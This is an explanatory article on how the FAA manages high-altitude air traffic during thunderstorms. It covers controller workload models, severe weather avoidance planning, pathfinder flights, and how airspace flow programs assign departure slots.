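# Airspace flow programs, playbook reroutes and severe weather avoidance planning

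## Why thunderstorms overload air traffic controllers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, uses airspace flow programs, playbook reroutes and severe weather avoidance plans when thunderstorms block the usual high-altitude routes. These measures keep traffic within the limits of what human controllers can attend to. An airspace flow program caps the number of flights that may enter a stretch of airspace each hour. A playbook reroute sends flights along a path that FAA facilities agreed on beforehand, and a severe weather avoidance plan coordinates the two.

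### Sectors, centers and the Command Center

The FAA handles flights between airports from 20 en route centers. Each center covers several states and is divided into sectors that differ in area and altitude, as AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control* explains. Over a busy area, one sector may reach up to 18,000 feet, another from 18,000 to 28,000, and a third from 29,000 to 60,000. One controller or a small team works each sector, keeps the aircraft in it apart, and hands each one to the next sector as it leaves. Cho, Welch and Underhill (2011), in *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather*, put the number of sectors in the 20 centers at 790. Palopo, Chatterji and Lee, in *Interaction of Airspace Partitions and Traffic Flow Management Delay*, counted 373 sectors from 24,000 feet upward in service on 3 May 2007. The capacity of these high sectors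 ranged from 9 to 23 aircraft and averaged about 17.

In good weather, a sector's traffic limit depends mostly on what a controller can safely manage rather than on physical room, as Palopo and colleagues note. A model by Cho and colleagues divides a controller's work into a constant background load, tasks that recur for every aircraft in the sector, hand-offs between sectors, and conflicts (pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other). Based on simulation experiments, the model sets the load a controller can sustain at about 80% of working time. Background work takes up 10%. Fitting the model to the peak traffic of all 790 sectors gave estimates of 1.3% of the controller's time for each aircraft's recurring tasks and 13 seconds for each aircraft's hand-off.

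With these values, seventeen aircraft that each spend ten minutes in the sector take up roughly 22% of the controller's time in recurring tasks and 37% in hand-offs. The background load brings the total to 69%, which leaves 11% for conflicts before the controller reaches the limit. Conflict work grows with the square of the number of aircraft, because each new arrival can conflict with all the others, so the last few aircraft add the most work.

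The FAA's traffic software raises an alert when the number of aircraft predicted for a sector in any 15-minute interval exceeds a set threshold (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014, *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors*).

Traffic managers respond to such an alert. They don't separate aircraft themselves, but they influence how many aircraft controllers will have to handle. AOPA's *Traffic Flow Management*, written for private pilots, explains that every en route center has a traffic management unit and that the Command Center in Virginia oversees the flow of traffic nationwide. The FAA calls any measure that fits traffic to capacity a traffic management initiative. Because every initiative delays someone, the FAA's order *Traffic Management Initiatives* requires managers to use the least restrictive method available.

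High-altitude sectors need little traffic management on a clear day, but they need more during thunderstorms. Palopo and colleagues simulated about 50,000 flights in storm-free conditions and found that about 360 high-altitude sectors, slightly fewer than the FAA was running, were enough that delays depended only on airport capacity.

### What a line of storms does to a sector

Pilots turn away from severe thunderstorms because they cannot safely fly through them and often cannot climb over them, and a line of storms may be too wide to go around (AviationPros, *summer thunderstorms could delay air travel*). Whether a pilot deviates depends on the storm's intensity and its height relative to the aircraft, which were the two most useful predictors in work at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (Weber, Evans and colleagues, 2007, *Air Traffic Management Decision Support During Convective Weather*). A storm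 that blocks a route at 27,000 feet may leave it open at 39,000 feet.

Next, storms close jet routes, the defined airways where high-altitude traffic concentrates. According to *Model Estimates of Traffic Reduction in Storm Impacted En Route Airspace* (Martin, 2007), one high sector of the Cleveland center contains eleven of them. A route closes when storm cells leave no clear path within its width, even if much of the surrounding sector is free of weather. Weber and colleagues observe that storms rarely shut an area down completely, but that they disrupt a system built on structured routes and on flight plans made in advance.

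Aircraft from the closed routes then crowd into the remaining gaps in the line of storms. A gap can close before the centers and airlines have agreed to use it, and the aircraft heading for it then need another route.

To reroute one aircraft around a storm, a controller has to alert the crew, issue the new route, check that the pilot reads it back correctly, and coordinate with the next sector. A former controller consulted by Cho and colleagues said this takes 45 to 60 seconds if nobody mishears anything, more than three times the 13 seconds for a routine hand-off. The researchers' estimate of about 45 seconds is approximate, because they fitted their model to traffic counts on days with storms rather than timing controllers at work, but it agrees well with the former controller's figure.

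Rerouting was the largest source of extra work in their model under most conditions. Hand-offs came second, because storms shorten the time that aircraft spend in a sector. On 10 July 2007, flights skirting the front edge of a storm cut across one corner of a busy sector in the Washington center. An aircraft that crosses only a corner still needs coordination when it enters and leaves, but the controller has less quiet time in between. The third effect, more conflicts because the same number of aircraft share less usable space, mattered least until storms filled nearly the whole sector. Together, the three effects made capacity fall roughly exponentially as storms blocked more of the sector, up to about 80% of its volume. Beyond that point, capacity dropped steeply to zero.

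*Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity* (Welch, Andrews and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes a sector's design capacity, which applies in ideal weather with normal traffic flows, from its dynamic capacity, which is what remains when weather and altered flows have raised the workload.

Sector capacity can change significantly within 15 to 30 minutes, and such swings are common during thunderstorms, according to Robinson, DeLaura and colleagues (2008) in *Initial Studies of an Objective Model to Forecast Achievable Airspace Flow Program*. They mapped the estimated capacity of each sector at 1:00, 1:30, 1:45 and 2:00 p.m. Eastern time on 16 July 2005, a day of heavy thunderstorm delays in the Northeast. The pattern of open and blocked airspace changed from each map to the next. A restriction that suits a sector at 1:00 may therefore let in too many aircraft or leave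 usable airspace empty by 1:30.

These figures are estimates based on radar measurements of rain and storm height along the jet routes. They show how much of the route network was passable, which can differ from how many aircraft controllers could have handled. Weber and colleagues compared the day's traffic with a fair-weather average and found that it had generally fallen by more than the estimated loss of capacity. They attributed the difference to weather or congestion elsewhere, which sometimes kept traffic from reaching sectors with spare capacity.

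Martin caught both halves of this on another bad day, 27 July 2006, when storms sat over the Cleveland center. A sector of the New York center that normally held about seven aircraft at that hour had no storms in it and no aircraft either: the blockage to its west had led to ground stops that cut off its supply. Meanwhile the FAA was sending east-west traffic north around Cleveland, through a low-altitude sector of the Minneapolis center that usually handled five aircraft. At the peak it held about 25. Counts stayed well above the expected level for more than two hours. (Martin does not record how the controllers there coped, so the case demonstrates a surge and not necessarily an overload.)

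The same day produced a counterexample. Storms covered the main routes through a large sector of the Chicago center, and Martin's model estimated that the sector could handle only one aircraft. Eleven were flying there, one more than on a normal day, because the controllers had clear airspace to the north and turned the traffic into it. Controllers can make up for a good deal of blocked airspace when they have clear airspace nearby and time to use it, but the crowded Northeast tends to be short of both.

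### The older tools

A traffic manager who expects too many aircraft in a sector can reduce the flow of airborne traffic into it or hold some flights on the ground. The FAA had three standard ways of doing this well before 2006 and still uses all of them.

A *miles-in-trail* restriction sets the number of miles that must separate successive aircraft on a given route, over a given point or bound for a given airport. The FAA uses it to break traffic into manageable flows and to leave room for other aircraft to merge. At a ground speed of 480 knots, a restriction of 20 miles-in-trail lets one aircraft pass every two and a half minutes, or 24 an hour. The upstream facility has to create that spacing by slowing or turning aircraft, so its controllers take on part of the work. Neighboring facilities may agree on restrictions of up to ten miles on their own. Longer restrictions need the Command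 Center's approval, and a request for 40 miles or more requires a conference with it.

A *ground stop* keeps aircraft on the ground if they meet some criterion, such as being bound for San Francisco or having a route through a particular sector. Ground stops override every other initiative and normally come with little or no warning, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management*. Managers are supposed to look for alternatives before they order one, because it is one of the harshest measures available.

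The Command Center applies a *ground delay program* to one airport that expects more arrivals than it can accept, and gives each inbound flight an arrival slot. The flight's expect departure clearance time (EDCT), when it may expect to take off, is the slot time minus the estimated flying time. A flight with a 6:00 p.m. slot and 90 minutes to fly would take off at 4:30 p.m. Passengers still wait, but the aircraft waits at the gate or on the taxiway instead of in a holding pattern, where it would burn fuel and occupy a controller.

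### Airport programs for distant storms

Thunderstorms contributed to record numbers of delays and cancellations in 1999. The White House responded in March 2000 with an initiative called Spring 2000, under which the FAA and the airlines were to plan for bad weather together. The initiative also gave the Command Center wider authority to route aircraft around storms (Business Travel News, *Clinton Wages Weather War*).

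The following summer was worse. Through July 2000, delays were 10.4% higher than in the same months of 1999, according to FAA figures in News On 6's *Flight Delays on Record Pace* (2000). Over the full year, delays rose 19% to 1,234 flights a day and cost the carriers $6.5 billion; David Field of FlightGlobal called it the worst year on record. According to AviationPros, thousands of passengers slept on terminal floors or sat in aircraft waiting on runways.

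Full aircraft and work slowdowns also worsened delays that summer, according to Fox News' *gloomy picture for flight delays*, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of storms. Researchers have also disagreed about how thunderstorms cause delays. Evans (2004) describes one school that blamed blocked routes between airports and another that blamed storms over or near the airports. Official categories are of limited help. Severe weather directly accounted for only about 6% of airline delays between June 2003 and August 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aviation Congestion and Delay*, but a separate category, with 31%, included delays that arose because the air traffic system could not cope with weather and congestion.

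Traffic managers had no suitable tool for storms on the routes between airports. They could reduce the flow into a sector with miles-in-trail restrictions and ground stops, but ground delay programs, which assigned orderly departure times across the country, worked only for airports. When storms blocked airspace on the way to the Northeast, the Command Center therefore ran ground delay programs at several of the busiest airports at once to reduce the traffic crossing the weather hundreds of miles away.

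Delaying flights to an airport is an imprecise way to reduce traffic in a piece of airspace. Suppose that storms over western Pennsylvania are overloading the sectors there, and the Command Center starts a ground delay program at Newark. The program delays a flight from Chicago that would have crossed Pennsylvania, but it also delays a flight from Miami that would have come up the Atlantic coast, far from the storms. A flight from Chicago to Hartford crosses the same crowded sectors but leaves on time because Hartford has no program. Traffic in those sectors therefore falls by less than Newark's arrivals do, and a manager who needs a larger reduction has to delay more flights that would never have crossed them.

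The FAA acknowledged in *Airspace Flow Program* (2006), its explanation of the reform for pilots, that the old practice often delayed flights that did not directly contribute to the problem and gave no delay to others that crossed the constrained airspace. It also put a disproportionate share of the delay on a few airports, usually the busiest. Mike Cirillo, an FAA vice president, made the same complaint in AviationPros' *New FAA System Could Reduce Flight Delays*, which described hundreds of flights caught in blanket delays although some did not need to pass through the storms. Airlines and private operators had asked for a fairer method. The airspace flow program, which the FAA introduced in 2006, assigns delay to flights due to cross the constrained airspace, whatever their destination.

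## How the FAA plans a day of severe weather

An airspace flow program is one of the measures the FAA can use against a line of storms, and most of them work badly at short notice. An aircraft needs fuel for a longer route before it leaves the gate, and a flight already in the air can't wait out a delay on the ground. The FAA therefore tries to settle routes and restrictions in advance, in a severe weather avoidance plan (SWAP). FAA and airline staff developed the first one in 1971, according to the FAA advisory circular *Severe Weather Avoidance Plan (SWAP)* (1985). They wanted to leave pilots room to deviate, match the flow of traffic to the number of aircraft controllers could keep apart, and pick the routes most likely to stay clear.

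### The day before, and the forecasts

Planning for a storm day begins the previous afternoon. Airline meteorologists give a forecast to the colleagues who deal with air traffic control. Those colleagues take it into a conference call with the FAA known as PERTI (plan, execute, review, train, improve). An important point in the call for an airline is the critical decision window, which sets when the airline starts to carry out its own plan. This account comes from the FAA's *SWAP An Industry Perspective*, a 2025 briefing on the airlines' view, which opens by calling SWAP "a detriment to industry operations and customer experience."

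American Airlines' *AA Operational Summer 2025 Prospective* (2025) gives the airline's lead time as five to six hours, which it needs to decide which flights to cancel or move, carry out the changes, and tell crews and passengers. If the FAA announces a program at 2 p.m. for storms at 4 p.m., it is too late for most of that work.

The Command Center has to get forecasters' analysis of the severe weather and discuss it with the traffic management units at the affected centers. It then holds a conference with the affected facilities and airlines to tell them which routes they may lose. In 1985 the analysis began at the centers, where a meteorologist or weather coordinator gathered the data and went over it with a colleague at the FAA's central flow control office in Washington.

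The forecasts have changed considerably since then. For years the Aviation Weather Center, a federal forecasting office, issued the Collaborative Convective Forecast Product ("convective" refers to thunderstorm weather). It later automated the product to run around the clock all year. *There's a New Way to Spot Troublesome Aviation Weather*, from the business aviation trade association NBAA, explains that forecasters then added a written statement to flag smaller areas of concern. The FAA's traffic management training site lists a 2020 briefing on two other storm forecasts, CIWS and CoSPA, and a National Weather Service committee was still exploring improvements to CoSPA in 2025. The weather agency NOAA has since launched a system called DAFS with FAA research money. FOX Weather's *NOAA launches new weather forecast system to improve air travel safety* reports that DAFS runs on a regional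 model built to track severe weather.

How far ahead a forecast must reach depends on the decision. American Airlines needs one that is reliable five or six hours ahead, while air traffic control centers need about two hours to coordinate with their neighbors. Speakers at a conference for schedulers and dispatchers recommended that business operators look at public forecasts four days before a trip (NBAA, 2026). These lead times are long compared with how fast storms change. A morning forecast may justify planning for trouble over Pennsylvania in the afternoon, but it can't identify which gap between storms will be open at 4:15.

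### Who writes the plan

On the day, the traffic management unit of a threatened center can write a SWAP statement. Under the section *Severe Weather Avoidance Plan (SWAP)* in the current FAA order, the statement lists the routes and airspace the center expects to lose, the hours affected, and the measures it proposes. Those measures may include prearranged routes, airspace flow programs, and "capping" or "tunneling," which keep flights below their usual altitudes. The center sends the statement to the Command Center for discussion. The Command Center can then turn it into a SWAP advisory to tell airlines and FAA facilities what to expect.

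An early advisory may commit the FAA to very little. The 1985 circular includes a sample advisory in which thunderstorms are expected to form in a short line or in clusters after 1900 UTC (3 p.m. in New York in summer), and SWAP "may be implemented" after that time. An airline that reads it can load extra fuel for a longer route without yet having to fly it.

Regular planning calls connect these local plans. When the FAA introduced airspace flow programs in 2006, it also replaced the Command Center's severe weather unit with a strategy team. According to the FAA's *National System Strategy Team (NSST)* (2006), the team's leader, the planner, was responsible for the operations plan, which the team worked out on calls with FAA facilities and airlines. The team also coordinated New York's SWAP statement. By 2013, according to NBAA (2013), the Command Center was publishing a new operations plan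 every two hours from 7:15 a.m. Eastern time, with the expected constraints and the initiatives under consideration.

Airlines can give their views on these calls, but neither they nor a center can veto a decision. Under the current order, the Command Center is the "final approving authority for traffic flows and reroutes."

The centers must "favor and accept" traffic that doesn't normally pass through their airspace. Without this rule, a center could protect its own controllers by refusing flights that a storm had pushed out of a neighbor's sectors, and a reroute would need the consent of every center along it. The rule also explains how a quiet sector can suddenly become crowded, as happened in the Minneapolis center in July 2006. The section sets no numerical limit on how much traffic a center must accept, so the Command Center has to judge when a receiving sector can't take more traffic.

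A center must also tell the Command Center whenever a route or piece of airspace becomes unusable, or is expected to, and enter the information in the national traffic management log. If pilots or airlines decline to use a route, or flights deviate significantly from it, the center must record the identifications of at least two of those flights as evidence. When airspace has lost much but not all of its capacity, the center should use spacing restrictions to keep it open.

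A center whose plan affects other centers must coordinate with the Command Center, at least two hours ahead if possible. It must also tell the facilities in its own area which reroutes and restrictions are coming and when. It gives the sector that issues a revised clearance a new route to the point where it rejoins the airline's filed route. The two-hour target has barely changed since the 1985 circular, which asked centers to coordinate with one another's traffic management units on the same terms.

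### The order of options

The Command Center should work through the following options in order, "to the extent possible," when it draws up its plan:

1. expanded miles-in-trail, meaning wider spacing between aircraft or spacing on more routes
2. SWAP advisories
3. reroutes
4. ground delay programs
5. airspace flow programs
6. ground stops

The options near the top leave most flights free to depart, while the last three hold flights on the ground. An advisory restricts nobody by itself, but it may lead some airlines to change their plans before the FAA has to change them. The sequence broadly fits the FAA's least-restrictive rule.

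It is odd that ground delay programs come fourth and airspace flow programs fifth, because the FAA created the second to improve on the first. The section includes no explanation, but one possible reason is that an airspace flow program may delay flights to dozens of airports instead of one. In the 2006 briefing's list, the team went from miles-in-trail to reroutes, then to flow constrained areas, airspace flow programs and ground stops, with no ground delay programs.

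Miles-in-trail spacing may also be less mild than its place as the first measure suggests. The 2006 briefing reported that major facilities often complained that spacing restrictions were too widespread on complicated days, when a controller might have to apply different restrictions to flights on the same airway bound for different airports. The strategy team was to replace these with a single restriction per airway wherever it could.

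A more serious difficulty is that if managers try each option only after the previous one fails, the storms may arrive before the managers get to the programs that hold flights on the ground. By then many of the flights are airborne. This happened often enough in the New York region that the FAA and the airlines changed their approach there in 2013.

### The 2013 changes in New York

According to NBAA, the FAA had often taken a "wait and see" approach to storms in the Northeast. As a result, many aircraft diverted or taxied back to the gate on about 20 days a season in 2011 and 2012. The New York airports had also been accepting more flights than they could send out. Arriving aircraft then deviated around storms into the departure routes, while those that had landed filled the taxiways at La Guardia, Kennedy and Newark.

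A joint FAA and industry group designed a new approach for the 2013 season. The FAA would grade each day of forecast storms in the region from Level 1 to Level 3, the most disruptive, according to the severity and location of the weather. It would aim to identify Level 3 days the day before. The FAA would then start airspace flow programs, ground delay programs and required routes early on those days, without waiting for milder measures to fail.

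The group considered ground delay programs that would admit only 15 to 22 arrivals an hour at a New York airport. Two hours of such a program at the three main airports, and possibly at two smaller ones, would remove 100 to 130 arrivals from the system. If all of these came from the three main airports, each would lose roughly 17 to 22 arrivals an hour. This would make room for departures, and the group hoped more flights would be completed by the end of the day. These forecasts were made before the season began.

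Many of its elements remain in use. The duty to favor and accept rerouted traffic, which NBAA listed among the changes for 2013, is now in the national order. The afternoon call gives the FAA and airlines a regular chance to identify a bad day in advance. In 2025, American was still asking for early programs and early notice of escape routes out of New York and Philadelphia. However, it wanted programs with high rates, which would delay fewer flights than the very low rates of 2013 and still give airlines some predictability.

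The numbered levels don't appear in the SWAP section of the current order or in American's and United's briefings for 2025. The 2013 plan also included a coordinator for New York at the Command Center on Level 3 days. American reported in 2025 that it had pushed for a departure coordinator there, but that the arrangement was "not consistent."

### The 2025 and 2026 seasons

United Airlines' *United SWAP 2025* (2025) also proposed a dedicated coordinator to serve as the single point of contact and track which departure fixes were open. A departure fix is a point in the air through which flights leave a busy terminal area. A shared dashboard would show the load on each fix and the weather. United expected peak departures to rise from 4,830 on 15 May to more than 5,000 by July, so more flights would have to share the fixes that stayed open.

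United also proposed a set of routes called "South to go West." Flights from the Northeast would travel down the East Coast before turning inland, and one from New York to Chicago would go by way of eastern Tennessee. The detour is long, and United suggested it only for a handful of flights, mainly wide-body aircraft that carry enough fuel. It argued that getting even a few large aircraft out of a crowded airport could help everyone waiting behind them.

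Both airlines wanted earlier decisions. American objected to ground stops that the FAA repeatedly extends, because passengers and crews can't plan around them, and asked the FAA to switch quickly to a ground delay program instead. It also wanted escape routes issued while aircraft were still at the gate, where crews could file the new route and take on fuel. The joint FAA and airline team in Williams and Vital's *Flow Evaluation Team Yearly Review* (2025) had the related aim of shortening the time that facilities and airlines spend agreeing on routes.

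The FAA met airlines and the controllers' union in April 2025 and announced new sectors at very high altitude over the Jacksonville center to add airspace capacity for summer 2025, according to its *2025 Summer Air Traffic Operational Summit Readout* (2025).

The published plans for 2026 deal more with traffic volume than with storms. The FAA (2026) forecast 5.4 million flights between Memorial Day and Labor Day, with more than 54,000 on the busiest day of the Memorial Day period. The agency also planned to cap flights at Chicago O'Hare during peak hours (Columbia Scanner, *FAA has a plan to reduce 'overscheduling' at Chicago's busy O'Hare airport*, 2026). Such a cap applies in all weather, but it leaves fewer flights to delay or reroute during storms. The FAA's training page for joint planning with the airlines, *Collaborative Decision Making*, lists ten SWAP reports for 2025 and has no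 heading for 2026.

### How a closed route reopens

Storms may leave a route before anyone is sure it is safe to use. A center must notify the Command Center when it can accept normal traffic again, but radar and forecasts don't always show whether the route is safe. In that case, controllers may ask one flight to try it first. If this *pathfinder* gets through, they can reopen the route to the waiting aircraft.

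A pathfinder, a flight sent to test a closed route, may not get through. On 31 July 2024, Delta flight 569 tried to test LANNA, a closed departure fix in the New York area, but storms forced it to turn toward another fix. *Collaborative Decision-Making and Optimal Utilization of Pathfinding Flights during Convective Weather* (Choi, Idris and colleagues, 2026) takes the case from the FAA's traffic log. A pathfinder gets to leave early, a large benefit after hours on the ground, but it risks turbulence, extra fuel use and a detour. Airlines and crews can refuse to act as pathfinders.

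An earlier paper by much of the same team, Choi, Anand and colleagues (2025), *Pathfinders in the Sky*, contains a simple model of this process. A departure fix is in one of four states: closed, waiting for a flight to accept, under test by a pathfinder, or open. In each time step the weather is good enough with probability *g*, a flight accepts with probability *a*, and an attempt succeeds with probability *s*. Good weather allows the search for a pathfinder to begin, and later keeps an open fix open. A refusal means another step of searching, and a failed attempt closes the fix again. Solving the equations for the long run gives the share of time that the fix is open:

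open share = [*sg*/(1 − *g*)] ÷ [1 + *g*/*a* + *g* + *sg*/(1 − *g*)]

The researchers searched the log for the word "pathfinder" and found 2,178 entries from 39 facilities between December 2022 and December 2024. They sorted the entries by key phrases and estimated acceptance (*a*) at 0.81 and success (*s*) at 0.87. With these values, the open share rises from about 7% when *g* is 0.1 to 72% when *g* is 0.9.

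Both rates are probably too high. The calculation counts every entry labeled "requested" as an accepted offer and a successful flight, although many of these entries record only that somebody asked for a pathfinder. It also leaves out the entries that name a flight and confirm its assignment, which seem to be better evidence.

Refusals matter less than weather in this model. At *g* = 0.5, the fix is open 29% of the time, compared with 30% if every flight accepted the first offer. That one-point difference could still matter on a crowded day. The 2026 paper models the fix as a queue that can release up to six flights per step when open. If 1.6 flights become ready in each step, the formula gives an average wait of 6.8 steps at the estimated acceptance rate and 4.6 with no refusals. The gap is this large because the fix is running so close to its limit.

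A worse outcome is that every flight refuses. The researchers imagined ten candidates, a mix of reluctant ones that refuse 88% of the time and willing ones that refuse 12% of the time. The chance that all ten refuse stays below 10% until nearly 89% of the candidates are reluctant. This is reassuring only if they decide independently. Pilots looking at the same storm are likely to reach the same conclusion, and when the researchers added a shared source of uncertainty, the chance that all ten refuse usually rose.

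The 2026 paper adds interviews with FAA traffic managers, dispatchers and pilots, and examines the order in which to approach candidate pathfinders. Choi and colleagues simulated an evening of 30 departures from Kennedy, including 14 eastbound flights that could serve as pathfinders. For each of these flights and each place in the sequence, they compared a run with a pathfinder to an otherwise identical run without one. They then searched for the best sequence from two points of view.

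Air traffic control did best by first asking flights already near the front of the line, because the total delay saved at the airport depended mainly on how soon a flight accepted, and moving one up from the back disrupted the queue. An airline dispatcher did better by asking later flights first, since they had the most waiting to avoid. Who draws up the list therefore affects which flights leave early, and may add some delay for the others. A laptop computed each sequence in 14 to 20 seconds on average and always in under four minutes, fast enough to use during a storm.

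Most of the benefit came from the first few offers, but the model's assumptions make that result hard to avoid. The model compares the time a flight would save with the trouble of taking part and the loss from a failed attempt. The researchers had no reliable data on the trouble or the loss, so they set both to zero. With nothing to lose by accepting, a flight always has at least a one-half probability of accepting, so the chance that a fourth offer is needed can't exceed one in eight. The researchers also assumed that 90% of attempts would succeed. Real crews who expect a rough ride may refuse far more often, which would make flights later on the list matter more.

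Meanwhile, a joint team from the FAA and the airlines recommended in fall 2024 that the two assess whether managers needed better tools for deciding when to reopen a route, and organize how facilities request pathfinders and airlines volunteer them. By the following spring the team had done no further work on forecasts, and Colley and Matuszewski (2025), in *Pathfinder Team Report*, admitted that "we dropped the ball on this item." The team had more success with a tool for communicating about pathfinders, in monthly exercises based on past storms. American Airlines was asking whether the tool could go into operation, and the team had not decided whether to continue or disband.

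## How an airspace flow program assigns departure times

The FAA introduced airspace flow programs in the summer of 2006, with six ready-made ones for storms in the Northeast and on the routes leading to it. In *AFP Concept*, a paper from before the launch, the agency intended them for storms around New York and Boston, in the Ohio Valley or near Washington, when forecasters had at least medium confidence that the storms would cover more than half of an area.

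The boundaries of the six programs roughly followed the borders of en route centers, and each program applied only to flights bound for certain centers. Controllers and airlines already knew those borders, so they could easily tell which flights a program would affect and which routes led around it. The FAA expected to extend the method to other places and to busy periods without storms. Managers later also began creating "tactical" programs to suit each day's problem, according to the FAA's *Airspace Flow Program Best Practices* (2011).

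In both kinds, software lists the flights due to cross a boundary, creates a limited number of crossing times, and assigns them in the order the flights were due. It then works back from each flight's crossing time to its takeoff time.

### Drawing the area and listing the flights

A program starts as a flow evaluation area (FEA), which consists of a region of airspace, a time interval and a set of filters. The software lists every flight that fits. A flight drops off the list when its operator files a route outside the area, and a flight that moves into the area joins it. The FAA's *Flow Evaluation Area (FEA), Flow Constrained Area (FCA), and Integrated Collaborative Rerouting*, a section of its traffic management order, requires centers to use FEAs to monitor areas of concern. Airlines can create private FEAs.

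Centers also use FEAs to decide whether they need a miles-in-trail restriction. A center draws a line along its border with a neighbor, filters for one destination, and checks when each aircraft will cross. Under the order, each minute counts as seven miles, so two aircraft crossing three minutes apart count as 21 miles apart. An FEA named ZDC_ZJX_EWR would cover Newark-bound traffic that the Washington center wants the Jacksonville center to space.

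A flow constrained area (FCA) is defined by the same elements as an FEA, but airlines and FAA facilities may have to act on it. Only the Command Center issues FCAs, and it states the required actions in an advisory. Instead of starting with departure times, it can ask airlines to send flights around the area, either by filing new flight plans or by submitting "early intent," a route preference sent before the flight plan. If enough airlines do so, the Command Center may not need to require any reroutes. Otherwise, it can direct centers to assign a default route to the flights still on the list.

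To set up an airspace flow program, managers first test the area's boundary and filters. They then convert the area into an FCA that Flight Schedule Monitor, the software that assigns the slots, can read. After that, they should not change the boundary or filters, because any change alters the list of flights and may have unexpected effects if the program starts soon afterward.

An airspace flow program's filters determine which flights it includes. The FAA's 2006 circular gives the example of a program for flights that cross a line in western Pennsylvania between 12,000 and 60,000 feet and land in the New York or Boston center's area. This program would include a flight from Chicago to Hartford but not one from Miami to Newark, whereas a ground delay program at Newark would do the reverse. The airspace flow program would also exclude a flight from Chicago to Washington that crosses the same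 line.

The FAA recommends that managers filter flights out rather than exempt them later in Flight Schedule Monitor. A filtered flight disappears from the list, so it gets no assigned time and its airline can't use it in a swap. It still takes up room in the sectors, so managers have to allow for it when they choose the program rate.

The list, officially the Aggregate Demand List, uses filed flight plans and early intent. For a flight with neither, it uses the routes the flight took in the past, because managers often need the list before airlines have filed. The FAA's Traffic Flow Management System (TFMS) uses the route and the expected departure and arrival times to calculate each flight's initial entry time, when it would first cross the boundary.

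Managers should give at least three hours' notice of a program if they can, counted from when they make the FCA available to Flight Schedule Monitor. American Airlines wants five to six hours for its own planning, but three hours gives airlines a chance to protect their slots.

Airlines also have a reason to delay cancellations. An airline that cancels a flight before the list exists gets no slot for it, but if it waits until the flight is on the list, it can cancel and give the slot to another of its flights. The FAA openly advises airlines to wait. Until they cancel these flights, managers see more demand than there really is.

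### From slots to takeoff times

Flight Schedule Monitor divides the program into 15-minute periods and creates enough slots in each to match the program rate, the hourly limit on crossings. The software then applies *ration by schedule*, in which the flight with the earliest initial entry time gets the first slot it can use, the next flight gets the next slot, and so on. Because the order follows the initial times, a flight doesn't lose its place when its airline reports a delay.

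Suppose a program admits 12 flights an hour, with a slot every five minutes starting at 19:00, and six flights are due within 12 minutes. The last two columns of the table show the result if flight D leaves the program and the software recomputes the slots. Delays are in minutes.

| Flight | Due at boundary | Slot | Delay | Slot without D | Delay without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19:00 | 19:00 | 0 | 19:00 | 0 |
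| B | 19:01 | 19:05 | 4 | 19:05 | 4 |
| C | 19:03 | 19:10 | 7 | 19:10 | 7 |
| D | 19:06 | 19:15 | 9 | – | – |
| E | 19:08 | 19:20 | 12 | 19:15 | 7 |
| F | 19:12 | 19:25 | 13 | 19:20 | 8 |
| Total | | | 45 | | 26 |

The flights arrive faster than the program admits them, so delay carries over from each flight to the next. The delay grows until flights are due more than five minutes apart. When D leaves the program, its nine-minute delay drops out of the total, and E and F are each delayed five minutes less.

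Ration by schedule determines how the delay is divided among flights, but it doesn't reduce the total. The total is the sum of the six slot times minus the sum of the six due times, which is 45 minutes whatever order the flights are in, provided no flight gets a slot before it can reach the boundary. If F took D's 19:15 slot and D took F's, F would wait ten minutes less and D ten minutes more.

The software works back from each slot to a takeoff time, the EDCT, as it does in a ground delay program. If D needs 50 minutes from takeoff to the boundary, it should take off at 18:25 instead of 18:16. The Command Center sends each airline a list of its flights with their slots and departure times, and the control tower passes the EDCT on to the pilots.

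Under the 2006 circular, a flight should leave as close to its EDCT as possible, but it may leave up to five minutes early or late. A flight that misses this window needs a new time. When slots are five minutes apart, as many as five aircraft could cross during a 15-minute period meant for three, even if every aircraft flew exactly as predicted. A late flight from the period before and an early one from the period after could join the three with slots in that period. The program therefore controls the hourly number of flights better than the spacing between them.

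When the programs began, airline crews could get their EDCTs more easily than private pilots could. A pilot at an airport without a tower had to check a website or contact a center, an approach control facility or Flight Service (the FAA's briefing service for pilots). Flight Service itself had to call another FAA facility to get the times, according to *AFP Concept*. Online briefings through DUATS, a web service for private pilots, didn't include them.

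Some pilots take off under visual flight rules, ask for an instrument clearance in the air, and then learn that they had an EDCT. Managers can hold the aircraft in the air, reroute it, offer it a landing en route, or let it into the area with little delay. Holding it in the air restores some of the controller workload that the program was meant to prevent.

### What an airline can do with its slots

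An airline can accept its assigned times or rearrange its flights among its own slots. Suppose C and E belong to the same airline and E is full of connecting passengers. C has the 19:10 slot and E has 19:20. If the airline swaps them, E's delay falls from 12 minutes to 2 and C's rises from 7 to 17. The two delays still add up to 19 minutes, and no other airline's flights move. These substitutions follow the same rules as in a ground delay program.

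An airline that cancels a flight keeps the slot. If one airline operates both D and F, it can cancel D and move F up to 19:15, which cuts F's delay from 13 minutes to 3. The cancelled flight stays on the list, so the airline can see which slot is open.

The airline can also route out by filing a new plan around the constrained area. The flight avoids the program's delay but usually has farther to fly. An operator that wants neither the ground delay nor the detour can land at an airport on the way and wait there until it is time to continue.

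An airline loses a flight's slot when it routes the flight out of the program. If the airline with D and F wants to send D around the storms, it should therefore first swap their slots, giving F 19:15 and D 19:25. It then loses only the 19:25 slot when it files D's new route. According to the FAA, airlines often move such a flight to the end of the program before they reroute it.

If the new route crosses another program's area, the flight joins that program as a latecomer and gets a delay similar to those of other flights entering at about the same time. By 2011, its airline could swap the flight with others unless the flight had already been a latecomer in the original program.

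### Flights that join late

A *pop-up* is a flight that wasn't on the list when the Command Center issued the program but has since filed or received a route through the area, perhaps because the operator filed late or a reroute moved the flight there. Managers can assign it a departure time in one of three ways.

Delay Assignment (DAS) gives the pop-up the average delay for the 15-minute period in which it is due. In the example, the average for the period starting at 19:00 is 7.5 minutes, so a pop-up due at 19:07 would cross just before 19:15, when D is due. The pop-up waits about as long as its neighbors, but it pushes traffic above the program rate, and seven aircraft cross instead of the six managers had planned for.

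The General Aviation Airport Program (GAAP) mode gives a pop-up flight the first unassigned slot at or after the time it is due. If none is left, the flight gets the maximum delay set by managers. This keeps pop-ups within the rate while unassigned slots remain. But it can reward operators for filing late, because a pop-up that gets an open slot right away may wait less than a flight on the list from the start.

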